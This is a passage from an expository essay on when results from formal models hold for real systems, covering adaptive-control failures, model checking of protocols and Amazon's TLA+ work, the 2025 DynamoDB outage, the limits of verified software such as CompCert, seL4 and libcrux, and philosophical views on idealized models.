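Others changed the algorithms. One repair stops the controller from adapting when the error is smaller than the expected disturbance, but it requires a reliable estimate of the largest disturbance. Another, proposed by Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović, makes the gain decay slowly unless errors keep raising it, but it gives up the guarantee that errors shrink to zero. New proofs showed that the errors stay bounded if the unmodelled part of the machine is small enough, which an engineer still has to establish for each machine.

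The 1980 theorems gave false assurance to anyone who applied them to a machine with an unmodelled lag. However, Rohrs's examples were simulations, so they showed that the algorithms could fail but were not evidence that any had failed in service.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

An adaptive controller had already been involved in a fatal accident before any of these proofs existed. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft used Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. The controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to quiver slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then lowered it. The system had worked on dozens of flights.

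On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance affected the aircraft's controls during a climb to 266,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin into a dive, but the MH-96 then set off a rapid pitching oscillation and did not lower its gain. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a controller modelled on the MH-96 and with one based on later stability theory. The newer controller kept control in conditions where the older one lost it. Their paper explained the accident 43 years after it happened, and the original investigators had already identified the oscillation. The comparison also favours the newer controller, since its designers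 knew which accident it would be tested on.

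## Finding design faults by checking an abstract model

Model checking uses a computer to try every possible sequence of steps in a simplified description of a design. This is sometimes possible for network protocols and programs because they advance in separate steps. The Gripen's engineers, by contrast, had to choose which stick movements to simulate, because a pilot can move a stick in endless ways. Model checking has found faults in published protocols and in Amazon's storage systems that careful reviewers had missed. But engineers usually fix such faults straight away, so the predicted failure seldom happens.

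To check a design, an engineer describes its possible states, the steps between them, and a rule about what must never happen. A program called a model checker follows every possible step from the starting state and from each new state it reaches, until it has visited all the reachable states or found one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of steps that led to that state, called a trace.

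Suppose two programs, A and B, each have to add $10 to an account that holds $100. Each program reads the balance and then writes back a figure $10 higher. The rule is that the account must hold $120 when both have finished. The four steps can happen in six different orders:

| Order of steps | Final balance |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | $120 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | $120 |
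| Both read before either writes (four orders) | $110 |

A tester could run the programs thousands of times and see only the first two orders, because the gap between reading and writing is so short, whereas a model checker covers all six. Ten programs could run in about 2.4 quadrillion orders, but many of these pass through the same states, and the checker explores each state only once. But real software still has far too many states to search, so engineers leave nearly all of its detail out of the model.

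Leaving out the wrong detail can hide the fault. If the engineer models reading and writing as a single step, only the two good orders remain, and the checker reports no problem.

### Three messages and a dishonest user

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. People who analyse such protocols usually assume perfect encryption. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that they do so because no protocol could be secure without sound encryption, and they are looking for attacks that bypass it. An attack found under this assumption works however strong the cipher is.

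Once A and B have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages. Nₐ and N_b are random numbers that A and B choose for this conversation only.

| Message | From | To | Contents, which only the recipient can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Nₐ and A's name |
| 2 | B | A | Nₐ and N_b |
| 3 | A | B | N_b |

When A gets Nₐ back, it concludes that B is there, because only B could have read the first message. B concludes the same about A when it gets N_b back.

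In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol with BAN logic, a set of rules for working out what each participant is entitled to believe. They raised no objection to this exchange, but their logic assumed that the participants were honest.

Lowe dropped that assumption in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. In Lowe's model, the intruder is an ordinary network user with a public key, and other users may start conversations with the intruder. The intruder can intercept, replay and invent messages, but can't decrypt a message meant for someone else. The model checker FDR found a sequence of eight events after which B wrongly believed that A was talking to it.

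The attack begins when A contacts the intruder for some legitimate reason. The intruder decrypts A's first message, re-encrypts it for B, and sends it in A's name. B replies with Nₐ and N_b, encrypted for A. The intruder can't read this reply but passes it to A, who is expecting a message of this form from the intruder. A decrypts it and sends N_b to the intruder, who then sends N_b to B, completing the exchange. If B were a bank that relied on this check alone, the intruder could give it instructions as A.

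The attack works because message 2 does not include its author's name. Lowe corrected this by having B include its own name, so that A would notice that a reply supposedly from I had come from B. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol, but it searched only a system with one A and one B, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

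The protocol had been public for 17 years, and Lowe notes that an incorrect proof of it had appeared in that time. The decisive change was to allow for a legitimate user who cheats. Lowe had already reported the attack in 1995, the year before publishing the FDR search, so the search is good evidence that a machine can find such a fault, but not that a person needed a machine to find it.

### A missing name in Windows

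Lowe's attack was on a published design, but a similar one worked against PKINIT, the public-key extension to Kerberos that handled smart-card logins in Windows. Kerberos lets people log in once and then use many servers on a network. In *Unbinding AS-REP from AS-REQ in PKINIT*, Cervesato, Jaggard and colleagues (2005) told the working group in charge of Kerberos that an attacker could get between a user and the login server.

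In the vulnerable mode, the user's computer sends a signed request, and the server replies with a fresh key. The server signs the key and a random number from the request, but nothing that identifies the user. An attacker with an account on the same network can intercept the request and replace the user's name and signature with their own. The server then encrypts its reply for the attacker, who reads the key, re-encrypts the reply for the user, and restores the user's name. The server's signature is still genuine, so the user's computer accepts the key. The attacker can now read the user's traffic with other servers, or impersonate those servers.

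As with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the attacker was a legitimate user and the reply did not securely identify one of the parties. Cervesato and his colleagues also idealized encryption, but they analysed the protocol with formal rules instead of running a search like Lowe's. Scedrov (2014) reports in *Formal Analysis of Kerberos 5* that Ran Canetti, who had advised the team on the specification's details, independently suspected that this type of attack was possible.

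On 9 August 2005 Microsoft (2005) issued an update for Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and confirmed that the fault was in the protocol's design specification. The revised standard has the server sign a checksum of the user's whole request. Cervesato and his colleagues proved that this stops the attack.

This counts as an anticipated failure because formal analysis revealed a flaw in software already in use, and Microsoft, the vendor, confirmed it. But Microsoft rated the flaw "Low" and knew of no attacks that used it. Scedrov accepts that administrators had more urgent problems and that the worst seemed to come from coding errors, which a model of the protocol leaves out.

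### Amazon's experience

Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, at first shared the common view that formal methods were useful only for tiny problems. Pamela Zave's work on Chord, a protocol that lets a changing group of computers share the storing and finding of data, persuaded him to try them. An expert group at MIT developed Chord, which won an award in 2011 for its lasting influence. Zave modelled it in a language called Alloy and found serious bugs in how it keeps track of its members. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), which Newcombe wrote with five colleagues, says that Chord had influenced several systems in industry, but that they did not know whether any commercial product used it.

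Newcombe found Alloy too limited for Amazon's data structures and chose TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport, who had also co-written the Byzantine generals paper. An earlier version of the article, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, lists the results for six parts of Amazon's systems:

| System | Part modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
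| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Copying data and tracking group membership | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | None found, but one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing the group | 1 bug |

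The DynamoDB bugs are the best documented. DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the copying mechanism, had tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which turned up several bugs in early versions. Rath then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and ran the checker on ten machines. The checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The bug had gone undetected in design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and the shortest trace that produced the loss had 35 steps.

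Newcombe and his colleagues were sure they would not have found some of these bugs any other way. But they were also the people promoting TLA+ inside Amazon, and they had no comparison group of similar designs that other engineers had examined just as hard without it. Some of their anecdotes are more persuasive. For example, Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff separately wrote quite different models of the same algorithm, and both models revealed the same critical bug.

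In the other, Bogdan Munteanu modelled an algorithm with a bug that had appeared only after months of testing. The checker found it in seconds. Munteanu then modelled the fix the team had already designed and reviewed, and the checker showed that the problem could still occur in another way. This case is the closest to a fair test of the method, because the engineers already knew the bug was real.

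Use of these methods spread, and a search of Amazon's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to a presentation by AWS (2023). Many engineers still found TLA+ hard to learn. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) describes a second language, P, that looks more like ordinary programming. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that customers would always see their latest changes, and removed several design bugs early on. Another team used both languages to shorten a database's procedure for confirming transactions from two network round trips to one and a half.

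### Failures that never got their chance

A trace proves that the modelled design allows a failure, but it doesn't show whether the failure would have happened in service, or how often. Nobody can find out once engineers have fixed the bug. Newcombe and his colleagues argued that a 35-step sequence was likely enough to worry about, because AWS had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated. This argument is reasonable for a company that handles millions of requests a second, but weaker for a system that runs once a day.

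A search that finds no bugs is harder to interpret, because the checker checks only the rules it is given. Some rules concern safety, such as never losing saved data, and others concern liveness, such as eventually answering every request. The search missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers had not asked for a liveness check.

The code may also differ from the design. Engineers new to TLA+ usually asked how anyone could tell that the program matched the model, and the article's answer was "we do not know". Proving properties of the code itself takes much more work. Amazon later built a tool called PObserve, which compares records of a running system with its P model, but it can only catch differences that occur in the recorded runs.

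### The outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers lost access to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region because of the kind of fault that model checkers are good at finding. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to DNS, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses.

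One Enactor fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and started to delete old plans. The first Enactor then replaced the new plan with its old one, which the second deleted. This left DynamoDB's regional name with no addresses, and the Enactors could not repair it. Engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the records.

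The flaw resembles the one in the bank-account example, because an Enactor checked a fact and acted on it later, when another program might have changed it. Two models explained the failure after it happened. Younas (2025) reproduced the race with a model checker within two weeks, acknowledging the benefit of hindsight. Murat Demirbas then adapted that model in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). His first version treated an Enactor's work as a single step, so the fault could not appear. When he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found the sequence that caused the failure.

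Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a conference talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that Amazon had no formal model of this component before the outage, though the team had many models of other parts of DynamoDB. The outage is therefore not an example of a model either predicting a failure or wrongly ruling one out.

Howard's team built a model after the outage and found that the original design was correct. The race came from small departures from that design that had accumulated in the code over the years. Howard concluded that a model written at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. Hochstein's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) goes a little further and says that such a model would not have caught the race, because the race did not exist when the system was designed.

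Engineers might have caught it with an up-to-date model. The 2015 article recommended using models to check whether each change to a running system was safe. But someone has to recognize that a change affects the design, and these changes were implementation details. After the outage, the team used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to compare the new model with the code that had been running. Some differences were harmless simplifications in the model, while others had led to the race. The team fixed the differences that had led to the race and repeated the comparison before turning the automation back on.

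Howard also said the designers had realized that a slow Enactor might install a slightly outdated plan, and had accepted this because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so old that another Enactor would delete it immediately. That required one Enactor to lose the competition for access to the records several times in a row, which was very unusual. A model checker would have tried that sequence along with all the others, if the model allowed an Enactor to fall that far behind.

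Such a search could not have found much of the disruption that followed. DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but customers could not start new virtual servers until 10:37 a.m. A management program had lost its claims on the physical machines during the outage and tried to renew them all at once. So many renewals were queued that they timed out before finishing, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system to break the cycle.

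Newcombe and his colleagues had warned about this type of failure a decade earlier, giving the example of a brief slowdown that causes retries, which cause more slowdown. They were describing a known hazard rather than a result from a model, and they knew of no practical way to model a real system so that tools could predict it. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulation to study such behaviour, but describe the tools as still at an early stage.

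## Verified software and the parts the proof leaves out

Amazon's engineers could check a model of a design, but they could not show that the running code matched it. Other teams write a specification, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do, and prove that the code itself meets it. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. This should catch the kind of error that survived for years in the paper proofs of OAEP and OCB2.

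The checker can't determine whether the specification correctly describes what the program should do. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

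A verified program relies on things that nobody has proved correct, such as the processor and the code that reads files from disk. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Nearly all the faults that researchers have found in verified software were outside that boundary or in the specification.

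### Programs on paper and programs on machines

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that proofs could make software reliable. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a program. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing that a proof can be about a program as a piece of mathematics but can't settle what happens when a computer runs it, because that is a physical matter.

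Murray and van Oorschot (2018) agree in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof applies only to a model. They give the example of row-hammer attacks, in which a program changes one part of a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. In most models of computers, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Every theorem about such a model is still true after the attack, but the computer is no longer secure.

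Verifiers reply that reviewers can use a proof to decide where to look. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, said in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation". An attacker or a reviewer could then concentrate on the proof's assumptions.

The two sides disagree less about logic than about how useful a proof is, which depends on how often the proved part of a system fails compared with everything around it.

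### A compiler with a proved core

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and usually rewrites it to run faster. A mistake in the rewriting can make a correct program give wrong answers. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently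 mistranslated others.

Testing also found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler. One test function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled code returned false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that interprets the source code, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that no PowerPC could run, although the assembler, which runs next, rejected them.

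Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle end, the code-rewriting stage that the proof did cover, but they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested. This is good evidence because Csmith's designers had aimed it mainly at the middle end and spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. But CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, and Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point arithmetic.

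CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to the conversions behind the front-end bugs. By early 2011, Csmith could find no wrong translations in the development version. Lipton's own blog repeated the result in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), 40 years after the 1979 attack.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in some precisely defined sense. The researchers read the code, ran it on simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

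| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested the wrong value, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the system's servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A single lost message could stop one server's users from ever seeing an update. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as modeled. This is true, but the guarantee does little for users whose server missed an update.

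The fault in IronFleet's build tool was in one way worse, because it undermined the proof itself. The tool searched the prover's output for a line giving the number of errors and stopped reading there, so it missed the later message that the prover had crashed. When that happened, it accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet triggered this fault because incompatible libraries prevented it from starting.

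IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request more than once. The code prevented this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this omission from the specification and did not consider it a bug.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, looking specifically for mistakes in how the systems carried out their protocols, and found none. The closest to an exception was a crash that occurred when one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and another ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

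For comparison, the same study sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, three of them in wide use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Proofs do seem to prevent protocol mistakes that experienced programmers still make, but even a perfect protocol proof would have prevented only about 2% of the reported bugs. Most of the bugs were in storage and management tools, and none of the three verified systems had comparable ones.

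### Timing leaks below seL4's model

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its first proof, finished in 2009, took about 25 person-years. It showed that everything the C code can do is something an abstract specification allows. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, added a proof that programs in separate partitions cannot learn one another's secrets through the kernel, except along channels that the system's designer has permitted. The proof covers 8,830 lines of C and assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some handwritten assembly code are correct.

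In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, an attack on most modern processors. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the problem with two lines of C:

`if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {`
`r = a[i]; }`

Suppose a program should read item i of a list only if i is within the list. A processor often predicts the result of this check and reads the item early to save time. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the value, but the early read has already changed the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can make this change depend on a secret, then work out the secret by timing later reads to see which are fast.

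The 2013 proof could not rule out Spectre because its hardware model did not include detailed timing. Murray and colleagues said so at the time, writing that timing leaks would need other defences and that ordinary hardware could not fully prevent them. They did not predict Spectre's mechanism, but anyone who had read the proof's stated limits would have known that it did not cover timing leaks.

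Many people probably hadn't noticed what seL4's proof leaves out. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although that count would include any pages denying such claims. Even people close to the project took a day to see that a rumoured processor flaw might affect seL4. On 2 January 2018 a developer wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the flaw seemed to defeat only a defence that seL4 did not use, so there was "nothing for us to do". The next day another contributor pointed to evidence that programs could read any part of a kernel's memory.

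In April 2018, version 9.0.0 of seL4 added defences on x86 processors against Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, according to the release notes (seL4, 2018). The project's feature table lists both defences as unverified.

Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in *Time Protection* (2018), in which the kernel controls what programs leave behind in the processor. The kernel gives each program its own share of the larger caches, clears the smaller ones when it switches programs, and waits until a fixed time before starting the next. But the x86 and Arm chips that Ge's team tested had no instruction for clearing some of this state. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), Sison reports that an experimental processor now has the missing features and that work on the proof continues. The finished proof will have to assume that the chip clears what it is supposed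 to clear.

Sison also describes a gap on the specification side of the proof. Programmers learn what seL4 does from its reference manual, but nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification matches the manual. A team verifying a program that runs on seL4 currently has to assume that the two match.

### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company in Paris, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library, and the related hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance". In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing reports of faults in both libraries. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since Cryspen sells high-assurance software and services and Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits.

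Kobeissi's paper describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, in the part that protects conversations against future quantum computers. Libcrux has separate versions of some code for different processors, and these versions used different byte orders. A computer stores a large number as several bytes, whose order determines the value. The bytes 1 and 2 mean 258 in one order (1 × 256 + 2) and 513 in the other. A version that uses the wrong order consistently can still read its own output, so testing each version against itself may not reveal the fault.

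The other four were in specifications and proofs. The easiest to follow concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a key that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328 and compresses some of them to d bits. To restore a compressed number y, a program calculates

3329y / 2ᵈ

and rounds to the nearest whole number. A common way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and drop the remainder afterwards. Compression divides by 3329, so it adds 1664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹, but the specification added 1664 there too. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832.

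Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", says the specification was wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists. This is slightly overstated, because when d = 11 the wrong and correct formulas both turn 0 into 0. The running code used the correct formula. Since correct code can't be proved to match a wrong specification, a full check would have exposed the mistake. But the build system was set to accept that part of the proof without checking it, while Cryspen's documentation listed the module as verified.

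Another of the four was a false claim in a proof that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The build system skipped the file containing the proof by default because checking it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned the check on.

### Cryspen's reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's co-founder Bhargavan (2026) replied to the first reports on 12 February. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, only partly verified, and that the project documented which parts were. Bhargavan admitted a fault in substitute code for a special processor instruction, having written the code but not tested it on processors that needed it, and said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. In response, Symbolic Software published the errors in the specification and proofs.

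The statement was defensible if "code" meant the code that users run. Kobeissi himself classified none of the thirteen faults as being in running code with a completed proof. But Bhargavan also wrote that the project rechecked all its proofs before accepting any change, which is hard to reconcile with the skipped files. Symbolic Software (2026) argued that the distinction between layers mattered for Cryspen's marketing but not to people whose systems had received wrong results.

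Bhargavan's best evidence comes from HACL\*, an older library that supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Its maintainers turned 245,000 lines of verified source into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and added 1,800 lines of unverified C to adapt it to different machines. In nine years of use, they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the proved code had correctly implemented a wrong specification. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, for example in the handling of byte order. This is the maintainers' own account and doesn't give a total, but there were many chances for a serious mistake in the proved code to be noticed.

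The two sides also fought over how to report the faults. Kobeissi says Cryspen blocked Symbolic Software's account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi had acted neither in good faith nor proportionately. Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

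Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but does not conclude that verification is useless. The paper says the two projects differed in how consistently they ran their proofs and described what those proofs covered. A follow-up, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examined the tool that translates libcrux's code into the proof language and found that the translation can differ from the program that runs, which is another limit on what the proof covers.

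### Two mistakes that have to match

Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for the good record of proved code. For such code to fail in a way the proof covers, a programmer must make a mistake and the specification or the checker must contain another that hides it. In the surrounding unproved code, a single mistake can cause a failure on its own. The advantage disappears if nobody runs the checker, as with the skipped files in libcrux.

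None of these studies shows that proof is the best use of a limited budget. In a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that proof should be compared with other methods given the same resources. Twenty-five person-years of testing and review might also have removed most of the bugs from a kernel as small as seL4. The compiler study comes closest to answering this objection. GCC and LLVM had larger teams and far more users than CompCert, but Csmith still found wrong translations in the parts of them that correspond to the proved part of CompCert.

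## Criteria for judging whether a model bears on a real system

The argument that a model's result holds for a real compiler, or for any other real system, has three premises:

1. In the model, the assumptions lead to the result.
2. The real system meets those assumptions, or departs from them only in ways that leave the result standing.
3. Nothing that the model leaves out reverses the result.

If all three are true, the result holds in the real system. A mistake in the mathematics invalidates the argument, as happened with OCB2, but most of the false assurances came from a poor fit between model and system or from something left out. These last two problems need different work in practice, even though leaving out air resistance is logically the same as assuming there is none. An engineer can check each stated assumption, but nobody has a list of everything a model omits.

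Koblitz and Menezes give an example in which leaving an attack out of a model reverses the result. Programmers can protect a secret key from timing attacks by adding dummy steps, so that the device handles a 0 in the key just as it handles a 1. But an attacker who can make the chip misfire can use those steps to find the zeros, because an error in a dummy step doesn't change the output. In a model that covers only timing, the dummy steps make the key safer, even though they expose it to this other attack.

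Philosophers of science have mostly studied how a model with false assumptions can still support conclusions about the world. They disagree, partly because they have different sciences in mind.

### Relaxing assumptions one at a time

In 1985 Ernan McMullin argued that scientists can justify an idealized model by gradually adding back what it leaves out. The ideal gas law is the standard example. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, using a constant R:

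PV = nRT.

The law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Van der Waals's equation corrects both assumptions, using constants a for the attraction and b for the molecules' size:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

In the van der Waals equation for nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the correction for attraction between molecules is about 0.2% of the pressure, and the correction for their size is under 0.2% of the volume. Compressing the gas to a hundredth of that volume raises these figures to about 23% and 16%. Engineers can therefore use the van der Waals equation to judge when the simpler ideal gas law is safe to use.

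Critics such as Michael Weisberg took McMullin to be asking for a complete description of the real system, which nobody has. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a weaker requirement: scientists need only compare the model with a somewhat more realistic one over a stated range of conditions. For example, van der Waals's equation still treats molecules as hard spheres, but it is realistic enough to test the ideal gas law against.

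Luo and Chua also accept looser comparisons. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities, until Roger Penrose derived singularities without it in 1965. He defined a singularity as a path through spacetime that cannot continue, whereas the older models had infinite curvature, so his result was closely related to the original but not identical.

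The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a model as a definition, which becomes a claim about the world when someone asserts that a real system meets the relevant assumptions. Alexandrova and Northcott combine this with McMullin's method of making a model's assumptions more realistic and checking whether the result survives. For example, if real bidders dislike risk and the model ignores this, a theorist can add risk aversion. But the designers of the American spectrum auction usually couldn't do this, because nobody could solve the more realistic models. Where such a model did exist, the results were often discouraging, such as a proof that no competitive equilibrium was possible.

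A small departure from an assumption can also have a large effect. Doyle showed that one optimal controller would become unstable if the actuator were just over 1% too strong. An engineer who knows that an assumption is nearly true still has to check whether the remaining error matters.

### Tendencies that stay the same

Nancy Cartwright proposed that models describe stable tendencies, which she calls capacities. For example, two positively charged bodies tend to push each other apart, even when gravity or a clamp keeps them together. A scientist can study the tendency on its own in a model, then add the other influences present in the real case. The model's assumptions don't have to be true of the real case, provided the tendency still operates there.

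Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, argues that physicists can study a force in isolation and use it to predict real systems because the force measured in a laboratory also acts outside it. Economic causes are less dependable. A well-known 1994 study found a case in which raising the minimum wage increased employment, but the effect may disappear where the wage is already high or the increase is large. When it does, according to Northcott, economists conclude that the tendency no longer exists rather than look for another force hiding it.

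Auction theorists expected open bidding to protect winners from overpaying, but Alexandrova (2008), in *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*, quotes the experimenter Charles Plott as saying that the effect was "simply unknown" when bidders made a series of bids for licences worth more together. Alexandrova also reports that Cartwright had come to doubt that economic models reveal capacities, because they contain too many restrictive assumptions. Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, recalls a long-standing view that critics treat economists unfairly over unrealistic assumptions.

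The idea of stable tendencies helps explain why feedback limits transferred to real systems better than most results about auctions. The forces on an aircraft add up in known ways, so Stein could apply Bode's integral to the X-29 without testing every combination of parts. But they stop adding up this way when a control surface reaches its maximum speed, as happened on the Gripen.

### Believable worlds and unfinished claims

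The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a chessboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest square where that is true. The board ends up sharply segregated, even though the rule never requires most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) uses Schelling's segregation model to argue against Hausman. If Schelling's claim applied only to cities that met all his assumptions, it would be a theorem about people living on a chessboard, with almost no bearing on real cities. Sugden thinks economists instead make an inductive leap. Mild preferences about neighbors cause segregation in the model, and people in real cities have such preferences, so there is reason to expect segregation there too, just as seeing it in Baltimore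 and Philadelphia is reason to expect it in Cleveland. Sugden considers the leap safer when the model describes a world that could exist, as a realistic novel does, with assumptions that fit together and agree with what people know about causes.

Alexandrova and Northcott object to judging models by whether they are believable, because people judge believability from what they already know, and nobody already knew which auction rules would work. Believability has also been misleading in cryptography. Many engineers in the 1990s found it hard to believe in an attacker with a decryption device, but the warning based on that model was correct. Modeling Bluetooth's elliptic curve as an abstract group without coordinates probably seemed reasonable, yet attackers used the coordinates that the model left out.

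Alexandrova and Northcott instead treat a model as an open formula, a causal claim of the form "in situation x, feature F causes behaviour B", with x left unspecified. In one simple model of an auction where the winner pays their own bid, each of two bidders offers half of what the item is worth to them. An economist takes from this the claim that such auctions cause people to bid less than the item is worth to them, then uses experiments to find the conditions under which the claim holds. These conditions may include factors that are not in the model, such as the bidding software, and may leave out assumptions that no real bidder satisfies, such as perfect rationality.

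The drawback of this freedom is that the model provides no evidence for the finished claim. All the support comes from the tests, and it applies only to the particular design that passed them. This describes the spectrum auctions well but fits the Byzantine generals result poorly. No experiment was needed to find the conditions under which three computers fail, because the proof already covered every procedure they could follow.

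### Results that many models share

In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins suggested trusting a result that appears in several independent models with different false assumptions. Philosophers call the search for such results robustness analysis.

A favourite example concerns prey x and predators y, whose numbers change according to

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy,

where the Greek letters are positive constants. Over time the populations average x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Now suppose a poison kills both species at a rate ε, smaller than α. This reduces α by ε and raises γ by ε, so the averages become

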